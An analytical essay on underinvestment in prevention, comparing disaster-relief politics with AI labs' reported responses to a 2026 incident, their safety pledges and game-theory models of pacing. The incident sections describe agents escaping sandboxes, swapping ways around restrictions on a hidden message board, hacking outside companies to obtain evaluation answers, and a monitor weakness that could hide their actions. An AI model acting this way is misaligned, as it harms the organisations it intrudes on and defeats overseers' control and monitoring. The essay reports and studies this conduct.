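Politicians have a similar problem with disasters. Between 1985 and 2004, the US federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on disaster relief and $195 million a year on preparedness, such as flood defences and contingency planning. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared this spending, county by county, with disaster damage and with votes in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The study controlled for lasting differences between counties and for national conditions in each election year.

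Disaster relief won votes for the president's party. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points there. Nationally, a 1 percent rise in relief spending cost about $122 million over an election cycle and won about 4,500 votes, or roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no significant effect on the vote, even though Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar of it prevented, on average, about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and about $15 in total.

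The $15 figure assumes a 4 percent interest rate and works that lose 6 percent of their value each year. At a 10 percent interest rate, the same formula gives about $9, so preparedness easily passes the investment test at either rate. But the estimate is imprecise, with a standard error that implies savings of about $1.60 to $13 in one cycle. It is also an average, so the next dollar would achieve less if governments fund the most urgent projects first.

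The evidence is mixed on whether voters ignore preparedness because they can't see it. Healy and Malhotra found that larger projects, which should be easier to notice, won no more votes than small ones. Projects that began and ended within one presidential term didn't help either, although voters could have credited the right president. The clearest difference was between direct payments to individuals, which won votes, and collective relief such as clearing debris, which did not, even though residents could see the work being done. Voters may simply prefer direct payments to public goods. That would be about as discouraging for AI safety, which gives everyone a little protection without paying anyone directly.

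Later research gives a more favorable view of voters. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, based on work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, argues that legislators underestimate public support for preparedness and could win votes by acting on it. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes a study by Michael Bechtel and Massimo Mannino, who traced opposition to preparedness spending to a lack of information about its advantages over relief. These findings fit the election results if people support preparedness when someone explains it to them but don't think about it when they vote.

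Bechtel and Mannino also found that a lack of personal experience with disasters does not explain the opposition. This is a reason not to expect too much from accidents, which are supposed to make distant harms feel real and so increase funding.

### The breach of Hugging Face

AI developers had such a moment in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents, models that carry out long tasks using software tools, broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the problems began two months earlier. The company ran its agents in sandboxes, many of them without internet access, but let them install software through an internal service called Artifactory. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note in Artifactory asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent used the service to reach the internet. The agents had been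 using Artifactory to exchange messages, including ways to get around the restrictions.

An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. On 4 July the agents' heavy use caused an Artifactory outage, and the security team opened an incident the next day. It removed exposed credentials, closed a known route to higher privileges and rebuilt the service. The rebuild happened to erase the message board, but the leaders of the response didn't know the board existed or understand what communication between the agents implied. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had regained internet access and built another board.

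One evaluation, ExploitGym, asked the models to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, and some agents stuck on those tasks began looking for solutions on other companies' systems. They found exposed Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and were running commands on Hugging Face's servers a day later. Some already had the answers, but had read a description of the test online and thought the grader would also check their method. OpenAI's version didn't, so the attack didn't raise the agents' scores.

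Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on 19 July, after the agents had gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day and disclosed its role on 21 July. It later called the incident a "warning shot".

Breaches by other developers' models soon came to light, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and announced on 30 July that its Claude models had hacked three organisations. On 5 August it emerged that Meta's Muse had hacked another company during tests by Irregular, a security start-up. Meta blamed a misconfiguration that had given the model internet access. After an inquiry by the *Wall Street Journal*, Google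 disclosed on 18 September that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It had guessed passwords in one case and found exposed passwords or credentials in the other two.

Google's case suggests that an accident may do little for safety budgets until it becomes public. Four months passed between the breaches and their disclosure, and outsiders had no reason to press for changes during that time.

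### What the companies changed

OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a limited, more secure way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the remaining workloads one by one. Many Astra workloads were still on hold on 18 August. The company moved safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first, which gave that work a temporary advantage over other workloads waiting in the queue.

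The company also extended its monitoring. Before July, it had mainly monitored internal deployments and frontier training runs, and had left many other runs that used tools unmonitored. The new rules required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools, for every model at least as capable as the company's Sol model. For Astra, they required monitoring for all use with tools.

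A second incident tested these arrangements on 20 September. An agent in a training run got around network restrictions to reach a public chatbot while trying to identify the author of a blog post. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitoring system detected this after about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for about two and a half hours, far longer than the 30 minutes allowed under OpenAI's August rule, although it is unclear whether this alert had the top priority that triggers the rule. A later review found similar cases that the system had rated as less serious than they were.

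OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models and their use inside the company. During the pause, it had teams of agents attack its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, some of which let them reach the live internet. After repairs, OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The models no longer had internet access, and the one involved in the September incident did not return to training.

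OpenAI had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what it had done. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) dates the release of the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, to 17 November, days before Anthropic's stock market debut. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised input and output prices 20 percent below GPT-6 Astra's, and a higher score than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work.

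Anthropic halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). It also moved about 150 engineers to new duties. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. Google does not appear to have announced a comparable pause.

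| Company | What it stopped or held back | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (September 2026) |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Permanently, with GPT-6.2 Astra following about seven weeks later |
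| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks |

These were real sacrifices, particularly for companies that are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another. But all the training pauses with a known end were over within weeks. OpenAI said its first pause put into action its commitment to slow down or stop, but acknowledged that it had not halted all research. On 30 November, Anthropic announced a further delay of at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that this delay was not a response to any specific incident.

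### Whether the extra effort lasts

A short pause can still have a lasting effect if the company uses it to build something permanent. OpenAI's isolated environments and network blocks remain in place unless someone decides to remove them, and the company has already paid most of the engineering cost. Monitoring is more vulnerable to cuts because it is a daily expense. It adds an overhead of roughly 20 percent to the monitored workloads, which a manager looking for computing power would find harder to justify after a year without a disaster.

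Du Pont had this problem even though its maintenance program saved money. Repenning and Sterman quote a team member who predicted that managers would take people off the work as soon as the number of problems fell. Corporate cost-cutting then led to large staff cuts and limited the program's expansion. In the successful programs they studied, leaders often reinvested the time and money that improvements had saved in further improvement.

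Anthropic could send its 150 borrowed engineers back to their old teams without announcing a cut to safety. This would be harder if they belonged to a permanent team with its own budget and a manager responsible for defending it. A rule is also more likely to last if it names the event that triggers it and the person who must act, so that nobody has to win the argument for a pause again after memories have faded.

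Government budgets offer some evidence of how governments respond to disasters. Healy and Malhotra found that relief spending rose significantly in counties that had suffered more disaster damage, but preparedness spending did not. Officials at FEMA, the federal disaster agency, told them that criticism after the Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 and Hurricane Andrew in 1992 had focused on failures to help victims, which was part of the reason the agency put more emphasis on relief.

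National spending on disaster preparedness did eventually rise. The three years before the 1996 election were the costliest for disasters in the data, with $61.8 billion of damage. Excluding grants to fire departments, preparedness spending rose from $1.11 per person in that period to $1.59 in the three years before the 2000 election, then fell to $0.53 before the 2004 election. The government had turned to terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and with the firefighting grants included, most of which were related to terrorism, the total more than doubled to $3.55. Five election cycles are too few to establish a pattern, but in this case total spending rose, and much of the increase went towards the most recent kind of disaster.

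Something similar could happen at AI companies. OpenAI responded to the breach mainly by containing and monitoring agents with hacking skills, and by training models to behave better. That was sensible after a hack, and some of it should help against other dangers. But a company can spend much more on preventing a repeat of its last accident while neglecting a hazard that has not yet caused one, and its total safety spending would still look adequate.

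In the week of the disclosure, attention was already divided between the accident, which strengthened the case for slowing down, and a rival's progress, which strengthened the case for speeding up. *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported alarm in Congress and the introduction of the Frontier Act, a bill that would let the government suspend dangerous AI development. A draft had circulated before the hack became public, so the accident gave new urgency to an existing proposal. The newsletter's lead story that week was Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose quality had caused a panic in Washington.

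By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, as part of a review under way since July. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found new weaknesses in the company's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

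### When a near miss reassures

An accident that causes little damage can also make people more confident. If AI agents escape and nothing terrible happens, managers may conclude either that escapes are dangerous or that they are survivable. NASA's managers saw warning signs before both shuttle disasters and concluded that the problems were survivable.

A run of harmless escapes is partly reassuring, but it can also be evidence of greater risk. Suppose a developer expects one escape a year, with a one-in-ten chance of serious harm, or 0.1 serious accidents a year. It then has ten harmless escapes in twelve months. It can reasonably conclude that a typical escape is less dangerous than it had assumed, and might lower its estimate of the chance of serious harm to one in 25. But escapes were also ten times as frequent as it expected. If they continue at that rate, it should expect 0.4 serious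 accidents a year, four times its original estimate. A manager who notices only that every escape ended well will cut the safety budget when the evidence supports raising it.

OpenAI's restart of its evaluations in July looks like a case of this, though the company's account suggests ignorance more than confidence. The people who repaired Artifactory in July didn't have the same information as those who saw the agents' messages in May, and they saw the outage as a service fault that they had fixed.

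The September review found a clearer example. According to Mediafax, when an agent failed to get the information it was looking for, OpenAI's process for interpreting alerts sometimes treated this as a sign that the agent had also failed to get out of the sandbox, even though its requests had already reached services outside.

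## What a company's own promises hold it to

A company can decide how it will respond to a warning sign before one appears, while no launch is at stake and nobody has grown used to harmless accidents. If it also makes that decision hard to reverse, the promise becomes a commitment device. AI developers have made many safety promises since 2023, but most are voluntary, so the main penalty for breaking one is a loss of trust among customers, staff and officials.

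### How a promise can bind

To make a binding promise, a company must specify when it applies, what the company will then do, and who will check. "We take safety seriously" includes none of these. A company includes all three if it promises to withhold any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until a named outside reviewer confirms that the safeguards work.

A purely self-interested company would keep such a promise only if

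chance that outsiders notice a breach × cost of lost trust > gain from breaking it

Suppose a company could earn $500 million by breaking a promise and releasing a model a month early, but losing customers and staff would cost it $2 billion if outsiders found out. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the expected cost is $400 million and the company releases early. If a witness raises that chance to one in two, the expected cost rises to $1 billion and the company waits. If a rival's progress then raises the gain from early release to $1.5 billion, the company breaks its promise.

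Companies have also used three ways of avoiding a promise that cost less than openly breaking it. A company can rewrite the promise before the trigger arrives, and if that costs only $300 million in lost trust, even a perfect witness won't stop it. It can also decide for itself that the trigger hasn't arrived, or make the promise conditional on what rivals do.

### The 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The promise was unusually specific, but it was vaguer than it looked, and OpenAI named no one to check whether it was kept.

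One person familiar with the team told Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that besides 20 percent a year or 5 percent a year, the pledge could also have meant 1 or 2 percent a year for three years and most of the total in the fourth. The words "secured to date" also tied the pledge to the computing capacity OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, a fifth of the original capacity each year would have come to 5.3 percent of everything available over the four years. At 5 percent a year, it would have been 1.3 percent.

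The early signs were poor under any of these readings. Six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it drew on the regular compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter, and received far less than promised. Executives routinely rejected its requests for extra capacity between budgets. OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 in May 2024, less than a year after announcing it, when its leaders Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled for compute.

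The sources disagreed about when the team's trouble getting compute began. Five said that access became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman and then lost his influence as Altman returned. Another said that the problem had existed from the start. Several believed that only Sutskever had enough standing to win arguments over the team's share. If so, the promise, though public, depended on one executive's position in the company.

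The *New Yorker* later put the team's share at around 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware, according to Tech Brew. That figure alone doesn't prove a breach, because it depends on which total the share is measured against. The testimony to Kahn is stronger evidence because it compares the allocation with the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Both accounts rely on insiders, possibly some of the same ones, and publishing the allocation would settle the matter. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. It could argue that safety work elsewhere in the company counted, since it had said from the start that it expected many teams to contribute.

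### Anthropic rewrites its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 was the first safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Early versions of Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If tests showed that a model had dangerous capabilities, Anthropic had to meet the standard for the next level before releasing the model.

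The policy had reached its ninth version by July 2026, when Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect. The table shows the changes that most affect how firmly the policy binds the company.

| Version | Date | What Anthropic changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3 |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Revised how the levels work and allowed six months between evaluations, up from three |
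| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrowed the threats that ASL-3 security has to withstand |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Dropped the unconditional promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Stated that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board, approve outside reviewers |

Before version 3.0, the policy did lead Anthropic to take on some burdens. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections after its evaluators found that the model might help novices make biological weapons. Those protections include filters on dangerous requests and tighter security around the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy the model.

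But the company had already dropped one promise linked to that moment. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that Anthropic was treating Claude Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model without having defined ASL-4, which the 2023 policy required it to do. A spokesperson called that policy outdated and pointed to the October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The original promise also covered detailed tests to warn that a model was approaching ASL-4, but Obsolete found none in the new version. The main list of revisions didn't mention the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

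Version 2.2 took effect in the same month as the release. Under it, the ASL-3 security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. The previous wording had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since insiders are hard to defend against, but Anthropic relaxed the requirement days before it first had to meet it.

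Anthropic also judges its own compliance. To its credit, it published a review of the first year that listed several lapses. It had completed one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Tests in one area weren't designed to provide the safety margin the policy required. Anthropic concluded that the lapses posed minimal risk and that the policy needed more flexibility and better tracking. It then doubled the time allowed between evaluations, arguing that rushed tests were worse. That's a reasonable argument, but Anthropic was extending a deadline it had missed.

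By early 2026, it had become harder to judge whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one for automating AI research, but admitted that such decisions relied on more subjective assessments than it liked. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, as it had promised to do for its more capable models, and two weeks later it replaced the policy that set these thresholds.

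### What version 3.0 gave up

Anthropic's earlier *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would keep risks "below acceptable levels". The commitment made no exception for cases where rivals pressed ahead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It will publicly grade its progress on the goals in a separate Frontier Safety Roadmap, but these "are not hard commitments". According to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge*, Anthropic also promises in the new version to delay development, but only if its leaders believe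 both that the company leads the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

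Gan's model gives some reason to doubt this, since restraint by one lab alone still lowered the risk, though far less than a common rule did. But the model treats all the labs as equally careful, so it can't represent Anthropic's main worry, that a company with weaker safeguards would take its place at the frontier. Anthropic's argument depends on how much safer it is than whichever company would replace it, and it isn't a neutral judge of that. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

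GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, narrowly sided with Anthropic, judging that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow in practice. Whether the change does more good than harm will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react. GovAI's defence of the rewrite is fair, but it means accepting that the earlier promise probably wouldn't have held when tested.

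The new policy makes Anthropic easier for outsiders to scrutinize. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months covering its public models and its riskier internal ones, and it aims to have credible outside experts review these reports. But the policy requires weaker action than before, particularly where the danger is greatest. For models that could help people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations for the industry. For models that could automate the work of a top research team, it recommends that companies make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states couldn't misuse or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. But Anthropic itself plans to pursue ambitious security research, log and analyse all critical development work, and test its models' behavior systematically.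 It says that, acting alone, it can't guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

A policy can promise less than another and still lead to more restraint. Anthropic said in version 3.1 of its policy that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. But that approach also leaves a company that has just lost ground to a rival free not to pause.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made its promises partly conditional in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework of that month sets out the safeguards it requires before releasing models with high-risk capabilities, but allows the company to lower those requirements if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

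To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done this, then announce the change publicly. It must also conclude that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met most of them. The last condition also ties OpenAI's minimum to the least careful company that can build such a model. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could give up most of its own and still meet that condition.

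Anthropic, by contrast, promises to follow its stricter recommendations when it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. This gives rivals a reason to improve, if they believe Anthropic will respond. OpenAI's clause instead lets it respond to a rival that gets worse. Under either policy, a single developer that holds out can keep a company's safeguards below the level the company itself considers adequate.

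OpenAI once made a much more demanding promise about rivals. Its charter said it would stop competing with another developer that came close to building AGI safely first, and would help that developer instead. Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, treated this clause as his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to his notes, as described by Tech Brew, he found as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a developer. Amodei now runs a competitor and has reason to remember the episode unfavorably. But if his notes are right, OpenAI kept the promise in its charter while giving Microsoft the power to stop the company from acting on it.

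### How often companies do what they promised

Researchers have checked whether companies across the industry keep their promises, but mostly promises that are easy to keep. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani, scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the US government from 2023 onwards. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and gave credit only for what companies publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent.

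The 16 companies' average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54 percent. A zero means that nobody outside the company could tell whether it had kept its word. The company may still have guarded its models and had good reasons for keeping its security secret.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and others joined later. GovAI counted 12 companies with frameworks a year after the Paris summit, so at least four of the companies that made the promise had missed the deadline.

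The Seoul text also commits its signatories, including Anthropic, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds they have set. Anthropic's current policy is in some tension with that promise because the company won't commit on its own to the industry-wide standards, though it could argue that signatories were free to set their own thresholds.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, has independent experts grade developers in its AI Safety Index, using public documents and companies' answers to a survey. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ overall, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent extreme harm from AI more capable than people. The grades combine many judgments, and companies that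 answer the survey and publish more have an advantage.

High marks in these exercises mostly show that a company publishes policies and runs routine tests. OpenAI's score of 83 percent is consistent with what Kahn's sources said about the Superalignment team, because allocating a fifth of its compute wasn't among the White House commitments. The scores are weak evidence of whether a company would give up a month's lead.

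### Anthropic's delay of November 2026

Companies have sometimes accepted that kind of cost. Anthropic delayed Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025 for further testing, and both Anthropic and OpenAI paused work after the incidents of July 2026. Anthropic offered its most expensive example on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic has also held back the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety projects and is now moving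 more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Many of the earlier group came from teams that train and run models, so the move took people from capability research.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial, given how close together the leading developers are. If a rival is three months behind, Anthropic has given up almost half of its lead. If a Chinese developer is six to twelve months behind, Anthropic has given up between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over that developer. These figures assume the whole delay carries through to the finished model, but staff may recover some of the time by preparing better data or avoiding failed runs.

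Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to help build its successors. This is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human involvement. Amodei himself recommends 60 to 90 days. If Anthropic produced a new generation every six months and each had to wait for the last, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8 percent, and 60 to 90 days by a third to a half. The effect is probably smaller, since researchers can keep using the previous model during the wait. Reuters reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and that Amodei thinks even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on the next one.

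The waiting period is still the better commitment device of the two. Its trigger and required action are clear, so an employee or evaluator with access could establish whether the company had kept to it. But the delay ends when Anthropic is satisfied, and the company hasn't published a standard that would let anyone else decide. Amodei's essay calls the actions first steps that the company hopes "to formalize over time", which suggests the company could still withdraw them easily.

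Outsiders have to take Anthropic's word for almost all of this. Customers can see whether it releases a new model to everyone, but they can't see when pre-training would otherwise have begun, how many people changed jobs or what the new model does during its first two weeks. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that a data centre training a successor looks from the outside just like one answering questions about recipes. The timing of Anthropic's announcements also makes its claims harder to check. It announced the delay on the last day of the month in which it had planned to start training. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), it had also disclosed its summer pause only after most of the affected training had resumed.

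Anthropic says it found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws during the delay. The number suggests a serious effort, but it doesn't show how dangerous the flaws were or how many remain.

The best independent evidence from that month comes from the research group METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI, METR estimated that the ability of Anthropic's models to do well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of this to help from AI. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for automated AI research at a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. METR's estimate uses a later starting point and covers a narrower set of tasks, so it doesn't establish that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. But it does make the company's own decision about that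 more important and harder to take on trust.

### Whether the restraint is self-serving

Critics of Amodei suspect that slowing down would benefit Anthropic. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that rules on pacing would burden new companies more than established ones. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* suggests that Amodei's September proposals might be meant to prevent government regulation.

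Most of these criticisms concern rules for the whole industry. They apply less well to a delay that Anthropic imposed only on itself, since that gives competitors a chance to catch up. The Tribune's charge also looks weaker after the November essay, in which Amodei asked for mandatory government testing and opposed barring states from passing stricter laws. Still, he presented the company's measures as demonstrating the principles he wanted in legislation, so the delay may also give Anthropic influence over the rules its rivals will face.

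The American Conservative adds that the evaluators Dario Amodei favors have ties to his company. METR has received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Anthropic should disclose such ties, but they don't show that METR's findings were biased. METR's report of faster progress is also less clear evidence of its independence than it may seem, because news that alarms people worried about safety may please investors.

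Anthropic had listed its shares on 19 November, and WPXI reports that they rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading in a volatile new stock is poor evidence of what investors thought, but the rise is a reason not to treat Amodei's phrase "costly delays", quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, as proof that the company made a sacrifice. Anthropic has published no estimate of the revenue it gave up.

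A promise can work as a commitment device by making restraint serve the company's own interests, and Amodei describes one way this can happen. He asks recruits who joined because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then nearly always take more interest in the practice. He calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top". His account is plausible because AI companies compete hard for researchers, but it is his own recollection and he gives no figures. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi worries that candidates may cite such practices just to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how much recruits care.

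The same critic objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and so pushes others to speed up as well as to behave better. Both effects could be real, and nobody has measured which is larger.

Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would reach that conclusion, or why anyone should expect it to stop then. As a commitment device, the statement names an action but no criteria for triggering it, and no outsider who could say when to stop. The company could face a smaller test in January if its safety work is behind schedule and a rival has just released a stronger model. It would then have to choose between extending its delay and deciding that it is satisfied.

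## Agreements between rival companies

Anthropic would find it easier to extend its delay in January if its rivals had agreed to wait too. AI developers have a reason to want such an agreement, since a catastrophe caused by one could ruin them all. But each gains by pressing ahead while the others hold back, and no court enforces the promises they have made to each other so far.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the race between labs to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. If developers were always in that position, talks between them would be pointless. Whether they are depends on how dangerous the race is and how soon each can see what the others are doing.

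### When two rivals can hold each other back

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that care only about profit and that no government restrains. At every moment, each firm chooses a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. The frontier is the capability of the more advanced firm. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research or society's preparedness, rises at a fixed speed, g, that is slower than racing speed.

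There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a shared hazard that tends to grow with the distance between the two. A firm that pauses above the threshold therefore remains in danger until safety catches up. A disaster ends both firms' profits for good. Until then, each earns

profit = e^(α × own capability − β × rival's capability)

where α measures how much a firm gains from its own progress and β how much it loses from its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together.

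The firms can either race forever or pace, slowing down so that safety can keep up. If two pacing firms are level, they race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, and the leader eventually waits for it.

To work out which pattern can last, Fudenberg and Koh reduce the danger of racing to a single number, the effective hazard. This is the constant rate of disaster that would make a race starting at the threshold exactly as unattractive as the real, changing rate does. They compare it with two borders:

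lower border = (1 − g) × (α − β)

upper border = (1 − g) × α

A firm that paces gives up 1 − g of its speed. If both firms slow down this way, each loses some growth from its own progress but gains some relief from its rival's slower progress. The lower border is that loss minus that relief. If the danger is below the lower border, racing is better even for the two firms jointly. A leader that slows down alone gets no relief, so the upper border is its full loss. If the danger is above the upper border, the leader does better by slowing for a while, even if its rival never slows.

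The table shows the borders for two speeds of safety progress, when α is 2 and β is 1.

| What can last | Effective hazard, if g = 0.5 | Effective hazard, if g = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Racing only | Below 0.5 | Below 0.2 |
| Either racing or pacing | 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Pacing only | Above 1 | Above 0.4 |

When the effective hazard lies between the two borders, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither can make that happen alone. In one of the paper's examples, the effective hazard is 0.9 and the borders are 0.5 and 1. A firm with a small lead earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once, and 0.3396, about 1.5 percent less, if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. It would slow down if it expected the rival to do the same after catching up.

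Each firm's best choice here depends on what it expects the other to do, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma. A public commitment could therefore change what both firms do even if nobody can enforce it. Below the lower border, the same commitment would have no effect.

Faster safety progress lowers both borders. With a constant hazard of 0.45, racing is the only option for the firms in the table if g is 0.5, but they can't keep racing forever if g is 0.8. A higher hazard also favors pacing. Patience does too if the hazard grows with distance, because a patient firm gives more weight to the greater dangers later in the race.

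Even under the pacing strategy, the leader keeps racing if safety is already far behind, because by waiting it would lose too much growth and remain exposed to danger in the meantime. Companies that postpone an agreement until the danger is obvious may therefore find that it no longer suits any of them.

### Why hidden progress weakens restraint

AI developers use models internally before releasing them, so rivals see their progress late. Fudenberg and Koh add this lag, L, to the model. If one firm secretly races while its rival paces at a fraction g of full speed, the racing firm gains a lead of L × (1 − g) before the rival can react. The lead is permanent because the rival can then match the racing firm's speed but not exceed it. If g is 0.5, a six-month lag gives the racing firm a lead equal to three months of full-speed work.

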